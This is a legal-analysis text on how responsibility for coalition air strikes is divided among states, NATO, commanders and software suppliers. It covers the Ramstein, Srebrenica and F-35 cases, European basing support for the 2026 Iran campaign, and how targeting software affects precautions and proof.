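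Coalition members could agree before an operation on a common fund and a standard of proof for payments. A family could then apply to one office without knowing whose aircraft had dropped the bomb. Governments that take great care might object to paying for an ally's mistakes, so the fund would need a way to recover the money from the country at fault. Members would have to let the fund's staff see enough of the strike record to identify that country.

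## Which state or organisation is responsible under international law

Before a compensation fund can recover its money from the country at fault, someone has to decide which country that is. Lawyers begin with attribution, the test of whether conduct counts as that of a particular state or organisation. They then ask whether the conduct broke a rule of international law. A state can also be responsible for helping another state break the law.

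Coalition forces that mistakenly destroy a farmer's water tanker have broken the law if they skipped a feasible check, but may not have if they checked carefully and the evidence misled them. A state can be responsible for such a breach even if no officer committed a war crime.

The International Law Commission, a group of experts elected by the UN General Assembly, published articles on the responsibility of states in 2001 and of international organisations in 2011. Neither set is a treaty. International courts treat many of the 2001 articles as customary law that binds every state, but less practice supports the 2011 articles.

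### When one state's forces serve under another

A state's armed forces are one of its organs, so what they do counts as the state's conduct even if they exceed their orders. Denmark is therefore responsible for what a Danish military pilot does. A software company is not a state organ, so its conduct counts as a state's only in special cases, for example if the state controls what the company does or has given it governmental powers by law.

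Under Article 6 of the 2001 articles, a state that borrows another state's organ is responsible for the organ's conduct if the organ exercises the borrowing state's governmental authority. According to the Commission's commentary, the organ must also act under the borrowing state's exclusive direction and control.

Coalition command arrangements rarely put one state's troops at another's disposal. In 2004 a Dutch officer at a checkpoint in Iraq fired on a car, and a passenger, Azhar Jaloud, died. The Dutch troops served under a British commander, but the European Court of Human Rights held in 2014 that the Netherlands had not put them at Britain's disposal. It also found that the Netherlands had failed to investigate the death properly. Denmark is in a similar position when a Danish jet strikes a target for an American commander, particularly if a Danish red card holder can refuse the target.

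### When forces serve an organisation

NATO has its own legal personality, so it can be responsible for what its own staff do. Combat units are harder to classify because their governments lend them to NATO but keep the power to discipline and withdraw them. Under Article 7 of the 2011 Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations, a lent unit's conduct counts as the organisation's if the organisation has "effective control" over that conduct. The test applies to each act, such as approving a target or releasing a bomb, so responsibility can shift between NATO and the lending state during one strike.

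The European Court of Human Rights at first used a different test. In 2000 some boys in Kosovo found unexploded cluster bombs from NATO's air campaign. One went off, killing Gadaf Behrami and badly injuring his brother. Their family blamed French troops, who led the NATO force in that area, for not marking or clearing the bombs. In 2007 the court ruled that mine clearance was the UN's job and that the Security Council also had "ultimate authority and control" over the NATO-led force. Since the UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, the court could not hear the case.

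Under that approach, governments could avoid responsibility for decisions that the Security Council knew nothing about. Britain tried the same argument after its forces held Hilal Al-Jedda in Basra for more than three years without trial. The court rejected it in 2011, finding that the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the detention. It added that the soldiers' acts remained attributable to the countries that sent them, even though the Council had authorised the force in Iraq.

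Dutch judges went further in cases about Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys in July 1995. Dutch peacekeepers under UN command had made several men leave their compound, and those forces then killed them. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the Netherlands had effective control over the decision to send the men away. It did not need to rule on the UN's part, because the same conduct can be attributed to both a state and an organisation.

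In 2019 the court held the Netherlands liable for 10% of the losses suffered by relatives of about 350 other men in the compound. The percentage was the judges' estimate of the men's chance of escaping their killers if the peacekeepers had let them stay, not a division of blame between the Netherlands and the UN.

In a NATO strike, the commander's approval would normally count as NATO's act and the red card holder's approval as Denmark's. The release of the bomb could count as an act of both. But a victim may have no court in which to sue NATO. In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the immunity of SHAPE and the Brunssum command in a dispute over fuel bills from Afghanistan. In practice, a victim's family would probably have to sue a state instead.

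### Aid or assistance

Article 16 of the 2001 articles covers a state that "aids or assists another State" in a wrongful act. The assisting state is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. According to the Commission's commentary, the help must contribute significantly to the act but need not be essential.

Article 16 applies only if the state receiving help has broken a rule that binds it. Suppose American forces strike a building that may or may not be civilian. The United States maintains that customary law contains no presumption that such a building is civilian. If the United States is right, it has not breached that presumption, and a European ally that helped with the strike has not assisted such a breach. The ally's officers would still have to apply the presumption to their own decisions.

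Article 14 of the 2011 articles applies a similar rule to organisations, so NATO could be responsible for helping a state commit a wrongful act. Article 58 covers a state that helps an organisation do so, but a member does not become responsible merely by acting under the organisation's rules. A vote in the North Atlantic Council would not by itself make a government responsible for everything NATO then did.

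The main dispute is over what the assisting state must know or intend. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the commentary says the state must give its help with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. Under a strict reading, an ally that shares intelligence to defeat an enemy is not responsible for an unlawful strike it did not want. Under a broader reading, near certainty that the help will facilitate a breach counts as intent. Opinio Juris' *Gulf States and Iran* (2026) cites the Commission's view that the intent requirement should not protect states where wrongful acts are "manifestly being committed".

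The dispute is harder to resolve when an ally supports many strikes. Suppose an ally's data supports 500 strikes, each with an independent 1% chance of being unlawful. The chance that all 500 are lawful is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The ally can therefore be more than 99% sure that it will assist at least one unlawful strike, without knowing which one.

It is more reasonable to judge an ally by what it knew about its partner's practices and what it did about them than by whether it knew that some breaches would occur. No armed force avoids every breach, so the second test would make almost any long campaign too risky to support. An ally that has read a report that its partner's staff dismissed warnings about old intelligence, and keeps sending data without asking for changes, is in a much weaker position than one that knows only that mistakes happen.

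### The duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions

The first article of each Geneva Convention requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for it. The ICRC and many states read this as also requiring states to do what they reasonably can to make other states comply. This is a duty to try, so a government that seriously tried to influence its ally would not be in breach merely because the ally ignored it.

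In a March letter to Britain's attorney general, Human Rights Watch (2026) quoted the ICRC's view that this duty is particularly strong for a partner in a joint operation. An ally that plans operations with another force and reviews them afterwards has unusual influence over that force. By that reasoning, a government whose officers work with an ally on a shared targeting system has a stronger duty than one that only sells ammunition.

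Britain, the United States, Canada and Israel read the duty more narrowly, as covering only people within a state's own jurisdiction. British ministers told the High Court in the F-35 case that this may be a minority position, but argued that there were no examples of states acting on the wider duty rather than just endorsing it.

### The F-35 parts judgment

In September 2024 Britain suspended export licences for military equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. Ministers had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the law of war and that there was a clear risk of serious violations. They exempted F-35 parts unless they could identify them as destined for Israel. Britain sends parts to a global pool from which Israel and the other countries with F-35s draw spares. The defence secretary advised that Britain could not stop supplying Israel through the pool without affecting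 every country in the programme.

The Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq challenged the exception. Two High Court judges refused permission for the case in *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (Males and Steyn, 2025), because Parliament had not made the treaties Al-Haq relied on part of English law, and because the government's decision affected national defence and foreign relations, which the judges regarded as matters for ministers. If they had been able to examine the international law, they would have asked only whether the government's view was "tenable", and they thought it was. In November, the Court of Appeal also refused permission (*The King on the application of Al-Haq*, 2025).

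The judgment therefore does not settle whether supplying the parts assisted a breach. Al-Haq had also argued that constructive knowledge, meaning what a state should have known, was enough to trigger the Arms Trade Treaty's ban on transferring arms for use in war crimes. The government argued that the state must actually know the recipient would use the arms that way, and the court did not decide which standard applies.

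A shared intelligence system can create a similar problem if members cannot withdraw their data from one ally without withdrawing it from everyone. Labels that control access by country let a government cut off one recipient while still sharing with the rest. A government that has them will find it harder to argue that it had no practical choice but to keep sharing.

### What allies gave the campaign against Iran

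The question of assistance became urgent for Europe when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. In *Europe Is Quietly Playing a Crucial Role in the Iran War*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, officials say bases in six European countries fuelled, armed or launched American bombers, drones and ships. OSW (2026), a Polish think tank, counted about 150 refuelling aircraft supporting the build-up, around 85 of them in Europe or the Azores.

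The table also uses reports from the risk-analysis company RANE (2026), The Spokesman-Review and Militarnyi (*Spain Refuses to Provide USA with Air Bases for Strikes on Iran*).

| Ally | What it allowed or refused | Its public reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | Refused at first, then allowed strikes from Fairford and Diego Garcia | Defence of allies in the region |
| **Germany** | Allowed use of Ramstein for communications, drone data and transport | Old agreements give it no influence over US operations |
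| **France** | Hosted US tankers, but blocked Israeli flights carrying US weapons | A tanker is "a gas station, not a fighter jet" |
| **Italy** | Hosted tankers at Aviano, but refused landings at Sigonella | US operations there "do not involve bombing" |
| **Portugal** | Allowed dozens of tankers at Lajes | Existing bilateral and NATO arrangements |
| **Spain** | Closed its bases and airspace to the operation | The UN Charter and its agreement with the United States |

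The US Navy repaired an aircraft carrier at a base on the Greek island of Crete, and American spy planes flew from the island to intercept Iranian signals. Spain's refusal moved some support elsewhere. Militarnyi cites flight-tracking data showing that 15 US aircraft left Spanish bases after the attack began and at least seven landed at Ramstein.

Article 16 covers help that is not itself an attack, so it can apply to refuelling even though French and Italian ministers were right that refuelling is different from bombing. If a bomber could not reach its target without the tanker, the tanker contributes significantly to the strike. A spare part delivered to a transport aircraft in Portugal has a weaker connection to the strike.

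Allies had to consider two separate bodies of law, one on when a state may go to war and the other on how it fights. If the campaign was an unlawful use of force, a state that lent a base could be assisting a breach even if every bomb hit a military target. If the campaign was lawful, that state could still be responsible for assisting a particular strike on civilians.

The UN Secretary-General and most legal commentators considered the attack on Iran unlawful. German parliamentary researchers called this the prevailing view and noted that a few lawyers disagreed (Bundestag, 2026). The United States claimed self-defence for itself and its allies.

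### Britain's limits on its bases

Britain had defended a similar decision in 1986, after American aircraft flew from British bases to bomb Libya. Libya accused Britain of sharing responsibility, and the British government replied that the raid was lawful self-defence.

In 2026 Britain did not allow its bases to be used for the first attack on Iran. On 1 March, after Iran had retaliated against states across the Gulf, Britain allowed the Americans to use them. The permission covered only "specific and limited defensive action" against missile sites used in strikes on regional allies (UK Government, 2026). In the UK Government's *Prime Minister's oral statement on Iran* (2026), Keir Starmer told Parliament that Britain had not joined the American offensive. On 20 March ministers widened the permission to cover missile sites that threatened ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House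 of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate*.

A state may act in collective self-defence only if the attacked state requests it. Orakhelashvili (2026), in *Diego Garcia, Hormuz, and all that*, cites a British letter to the UN that reports requests from at least three Gulf states. If those states asked for help against Iranian missiles, and a strike on the missiles was necessary and proportionate, Britain could lawfully have carried it out. There is therefore a serious argument for letting an American aircraft do the same from Fairford.

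Those strikes are difficult to separate from the rest of the war. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) casts doubt on whether anyone could tell which missile sites threatened only the Gulf states, since some had presumably also fired at Israel and at American forces. Under the British conditions, American pilots could attack sites that threatened only the Gulf states, but not sites that threatened only American forces. Just Security published a stronger objection, that strikes on missile sites were an important part of the unlawful campaign, so Britain could not help with them while disowning the rest.

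Software could have helped to enforce Britain's conditions. Each target entry could have listed the launches linked to that site, and a British officer could have rejected any target not linked to a documented attack on a Gulf ally. But when MPs asked whether ministers would approve targets and monitor results, the foreign secretary referred only to "longstanding operational arrangements", according to Human Rights Watch. Six weeks later, a defence minister declined in a written answer to discuss another country's operations (Carns, 2026, *Iran*). The public cannot tell whether anyone checked that the Americans kept to the limits.

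Human Rights Watch also argued that the conditions themselves showed that Britain had influence over the strikes and therefore a stronger duty to prevent violations. Germany, by contrast, said it had no influence over what the Americans did from its territory. If courts accepted that as a defence, governments would have a reason to ask their allies as few questions as possible.

### The Ramstein judgment

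German judges have considered what Germany owes to people attacked by American drones that rely on Ramstein air base. In 2012 a drone strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed two members of the bin Ali Jaber family. GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021) explains that a relay station at the base passed signals between pilots in the United States and their drones, because the curvature of the Earth prevented a direct link.

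Relatives asked German courts to make the government act. A court in Cologne dismissed the case in 2015, an appeal court partly agreed with the relatives in 2019, and the Federal Administrative Court reversed that decision in 2020. On 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court also ruled against them.

The court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad, even from another state's violations. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits*, this duty requires both a sufficient link to the German state and a serious risk that the other state will systematically violate the international law protecting life. The claim failed on the second requirement. heise online's *Ramstein landmark ruling* reports that the judges also considered Germany's need to be able to form alliances.

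This duty comes from Germany's constitution and is separate from Article 16. It could still matter if targeting software runs on a server in Germany, because the server might provide the necessary link, as a relay station might. The second condition would exclude an isolated error, such as one mislabelled water tanker. Relatives would have a better case if audits showed that an ally regularly attacked targets without checking whether its intelligence was still accurate.

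*No responsibility, no consequences* (2025), by ECCHR, which supported the relatives, criticises the court for requiring nothing from the government even though nobody disputed the base's central role. The ruling still gives later claimants a test they can try to meet with better evidence. According to BB.lv's *The Bundestag considers the US and Israel's attack on Iran a violation* (2026), the Bundestag's researchers did not rule out German responsibility for the use of bases in the Iran war, but found Ramstein's role unclear. Officials have since told the Wall Street Journal that the Americans directed attack drones from there.

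In *Völkerrecht konsequent einhalten*, opposition members Reisner, Becker and colleagues (2026) asked parliament to demand a government account of how the bases had contributed to the attacks, and to order the closure of any base whose unlawful use Germany could not rule out. The first demand would improve the evidence with few drawbacks. The second could, on an unproven suspicion, close bases that NATO needs for its own defence.

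### When an ally supplies data

In the hypothetical strike by Norway, Poland and Denmark, the 20-second clip that Norway gave NATO left out the man filling a trough from a hose on the vehicle.

If Norwegian officers never noticed the hose, Article 16 probably does not apply, because they did not know that their clip would help destroy a civilian vehicle. If they noticed it and sent the clip without a warning, Norway may have broken Additional Protocol I, which required it to take "constant care" to spare civilians because it was taking part in a military operation. An investigator would then not need to prove that Norway intended to help Denmark break the law.

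Norway's responsibility for a later strike can differ from its responsibility for the first. Once NATO has told Norway that short clips have led to a mistaken attack, Norway can no longer claim ignorance of the danger if it keeps sending them without context. A system that notifies data suppliers of such mistakes can therefore reduce harm, but it can also increase what their governments are responsible for.

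### When an ally supplies or hosts software

Selling general-purpose software is usually too weakly connected to a particular strike to count as assistance. The connection is stronger for a targeting system that the supplier keeps updating during a war. If a government learned that the software was turning old entries into target recommendations and still provided an update without fixing the fault, that update would be a new act of assistance, given with more knowledge than the government had at the original sale.

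A company usually provides the update. Its home state is not responsible merely because the company is based there, but licensing the export is the state's own act, as in the F-35 case. The Arms Trade Treaty may not cover such licensing, because its list includes aircraft, missiles and other weapons and their parts but does not mention separate software, whereas Article 16 is not limited to listed items.

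If NATO lends its system to a coalition outside the alliance, NATO itself could be assisting whatever the coalition does with it. It would be safer for NATO to state in advance which operations may use the system and to keep the power to suspend an account.

### When allies build a target list together

Officers who choose targets together do more than assist one another. If a Polish officer on a coalition staff approves the tanker as a target without making a check that was feasible, Poland may have broken the law through its own officer. If the officer worked only on NATO's instructions, the approval may instead count as NATO's act, or as an act of both Poland and NATO.

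A record of refusals can become important evidence of what a state knew. Suppose a Danish red card holder refuses to strike a vehicle because there are children beside it, and the coalition sends another country's aircraft instead. If a Danish drone then guides that aircraft to the target, the record proves that Denmark knew about the children when it helped with the strike. To protect both the children and its legal position, Denmark would have to withdraw its drone and warn the coalition.

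A group of international lawyers led by André Nollkaemper published the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* in 2020 to fill gaps in the Commission's articles. The Principles cover cases where wrongful acts by several states or organisations contribute to one indivisible injury. Under them, each contributor should have to repair the whole injury unless its part was negligible, and can then seek a share from the others. If the farmer's family had lost €300,000, it could claim the full amount from Denmark, which would then have to settle with Norway and NATO how much each should pay.

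That would spare the family from proving each ally's share of responsibility, but it could be unfair to Denmark if someone else made the larger mistake and the others refused to contribute. The principles do not bind governments, so a coalition that wanted to use them would have to write them into its agreement.

A court may also be able to hear a claim against a joint decision-maker but not against a helper. In 1992 the International Court of Justice let Nauru sue Australia alone, although Australia had governed the island together with Britain and New Zealand. In 1954, however, the court had refused to decide a dispute over gold because it would first have had to rule on the responsibility of Albania, which had not consented to the court's jurisdiction. A claim that Germany assisted an unlawful American strike could fail for the same reason, because the judges would first have to find that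 the United States broke the law.

Victims of air strikes face a further obstacle at the European Court of Human Rights. After NATO bombed a television station in Belgrade in 1999, relatives of the dead and a survivor sued the European members of the alliance. The court held in 2001 that the victims had not been within those states' jurisdiction, so it never considered how the allies had chosen the target.

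### Commanders and companies

A commander can be guilty of a war crime for ordering an unlawful attack, or for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under the commander's effective control. The second rule, command responsibility, applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and software does not count as a subordinate. If a program labels a school as a barracks and every officer sincerely believes the label, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

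The Asser Institute argues in its analysis of Minab that a gross failure to verify a target can serve as evidence of criminal intent or recklessness. It also says that failing to configure the software to use recent data would breach the duty to take precautions. The person who chose the settings, perhaps months before the strike, might therefore have to justify their decision as much as the officer who approved the strike.

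Many of the people involved are beyond the reach of the International Criminal Court. The Bundestag's researchers note that the United States, Israel and Iran are not members. Britain is a member, but Human Rights Watch points out that Britain has not extended its own law on the court to the territory that includes Diego Garcia.

The International Criminal Court can try individual executives but not companies. National courts may hear civil claims, and in 2024 an American jury awarded $42 million against the contractor CACI over the abuse of three men at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. That case concerned people who worked inside the prison. A claim about faulty targeting software would meet a different defence, which the US Supreme Court recognised in 1988. Under that defence, a military supplier can avoid liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the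 product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The last condition gives companies a reason to put warnings in writing. For example, if Palantir knew that users wrongly expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence, a clear written warning to its customers would protect both the company and the people near the target.

### The responsibility-gap argument

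The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 of a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. The people who make and use such machines may be unable to predict what the machines will do, so it seems unfair to blame those people for it. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons and concluded that none of the programmer, the commander or the machine could fairly be blamed for a war crime.

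A decision-support system leaves the final choice to a person, which weakens the argument, but a gap in criminal law remains. Small, understandable mistakes by an analyst, a software engineer and a commander can together kill a family without any of the three having the state of mind that a war crime requires.

The gap in individual accountability existed before AI. In the Kunduz case, for example, the German prosecutor found no officer with the required intent. The law largely closes this gap for states. A state does not escape responsibility because its mistakes were spread among several people, or because nobody can explain how a model reached its score. If its forces failed to take a feasible precaution, the state has broken the law.

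AI may also add to those precautions. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that commanders must check the reliability of the system that produced a target as well as the target itself. Approving whatever an untested model recommends does not count as verification. At the scale of a modern campaign, commanders cannot personally test the model before every strike, so this duty has to fall partly on the people who test the software and decide when staff may rely on it.

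Nobody would be legally responsible for some deaths, because everyone involved took all feasible precautions and was still wrong. The law already allows this when a human source lies convincingly. It would be more troubling if armed forces could produce the same result by buying software that nobody can check.

The evidence better supports the objection that the main problem is proof. If a recent photograph would have revealed the school at Minab, the United States would not escape responsibility by showing that the error came from an old database entry rather than an algorithm. Existing theories of responsibility are sufficient, but outsiders need the logs to find out who saw a warning.

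International judges have some ways to deal with missing evidence. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Britain sued Albania over mines that had damaged two British warships. The International Court of Justice let Britain rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the waters where the mines lay. But Britain withheld naval orders as secret, and the court did not hold this against it. A government that refuses to release targeting logs could hope for the same treatment.

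In the F-35 case, British ministers had themselves concluded that there was a clear risk of serious violations, and the judges still considered the decision outside their power, so better proof would not have been enough. Victims therefore need both evidence and a court or tribunal that can hear their claim.

Shared systems could make it much easier to prove that a government accused of assisting a breach knew what its ally was doing. Such governments have usually been able to say that they did not know. If their officers had the same target entry open, with its date and warnings, the log would show what they could have known and when. Some governments may respond by asking for less access, which would protect them in court but leave their officers less able to stop a bad strike.
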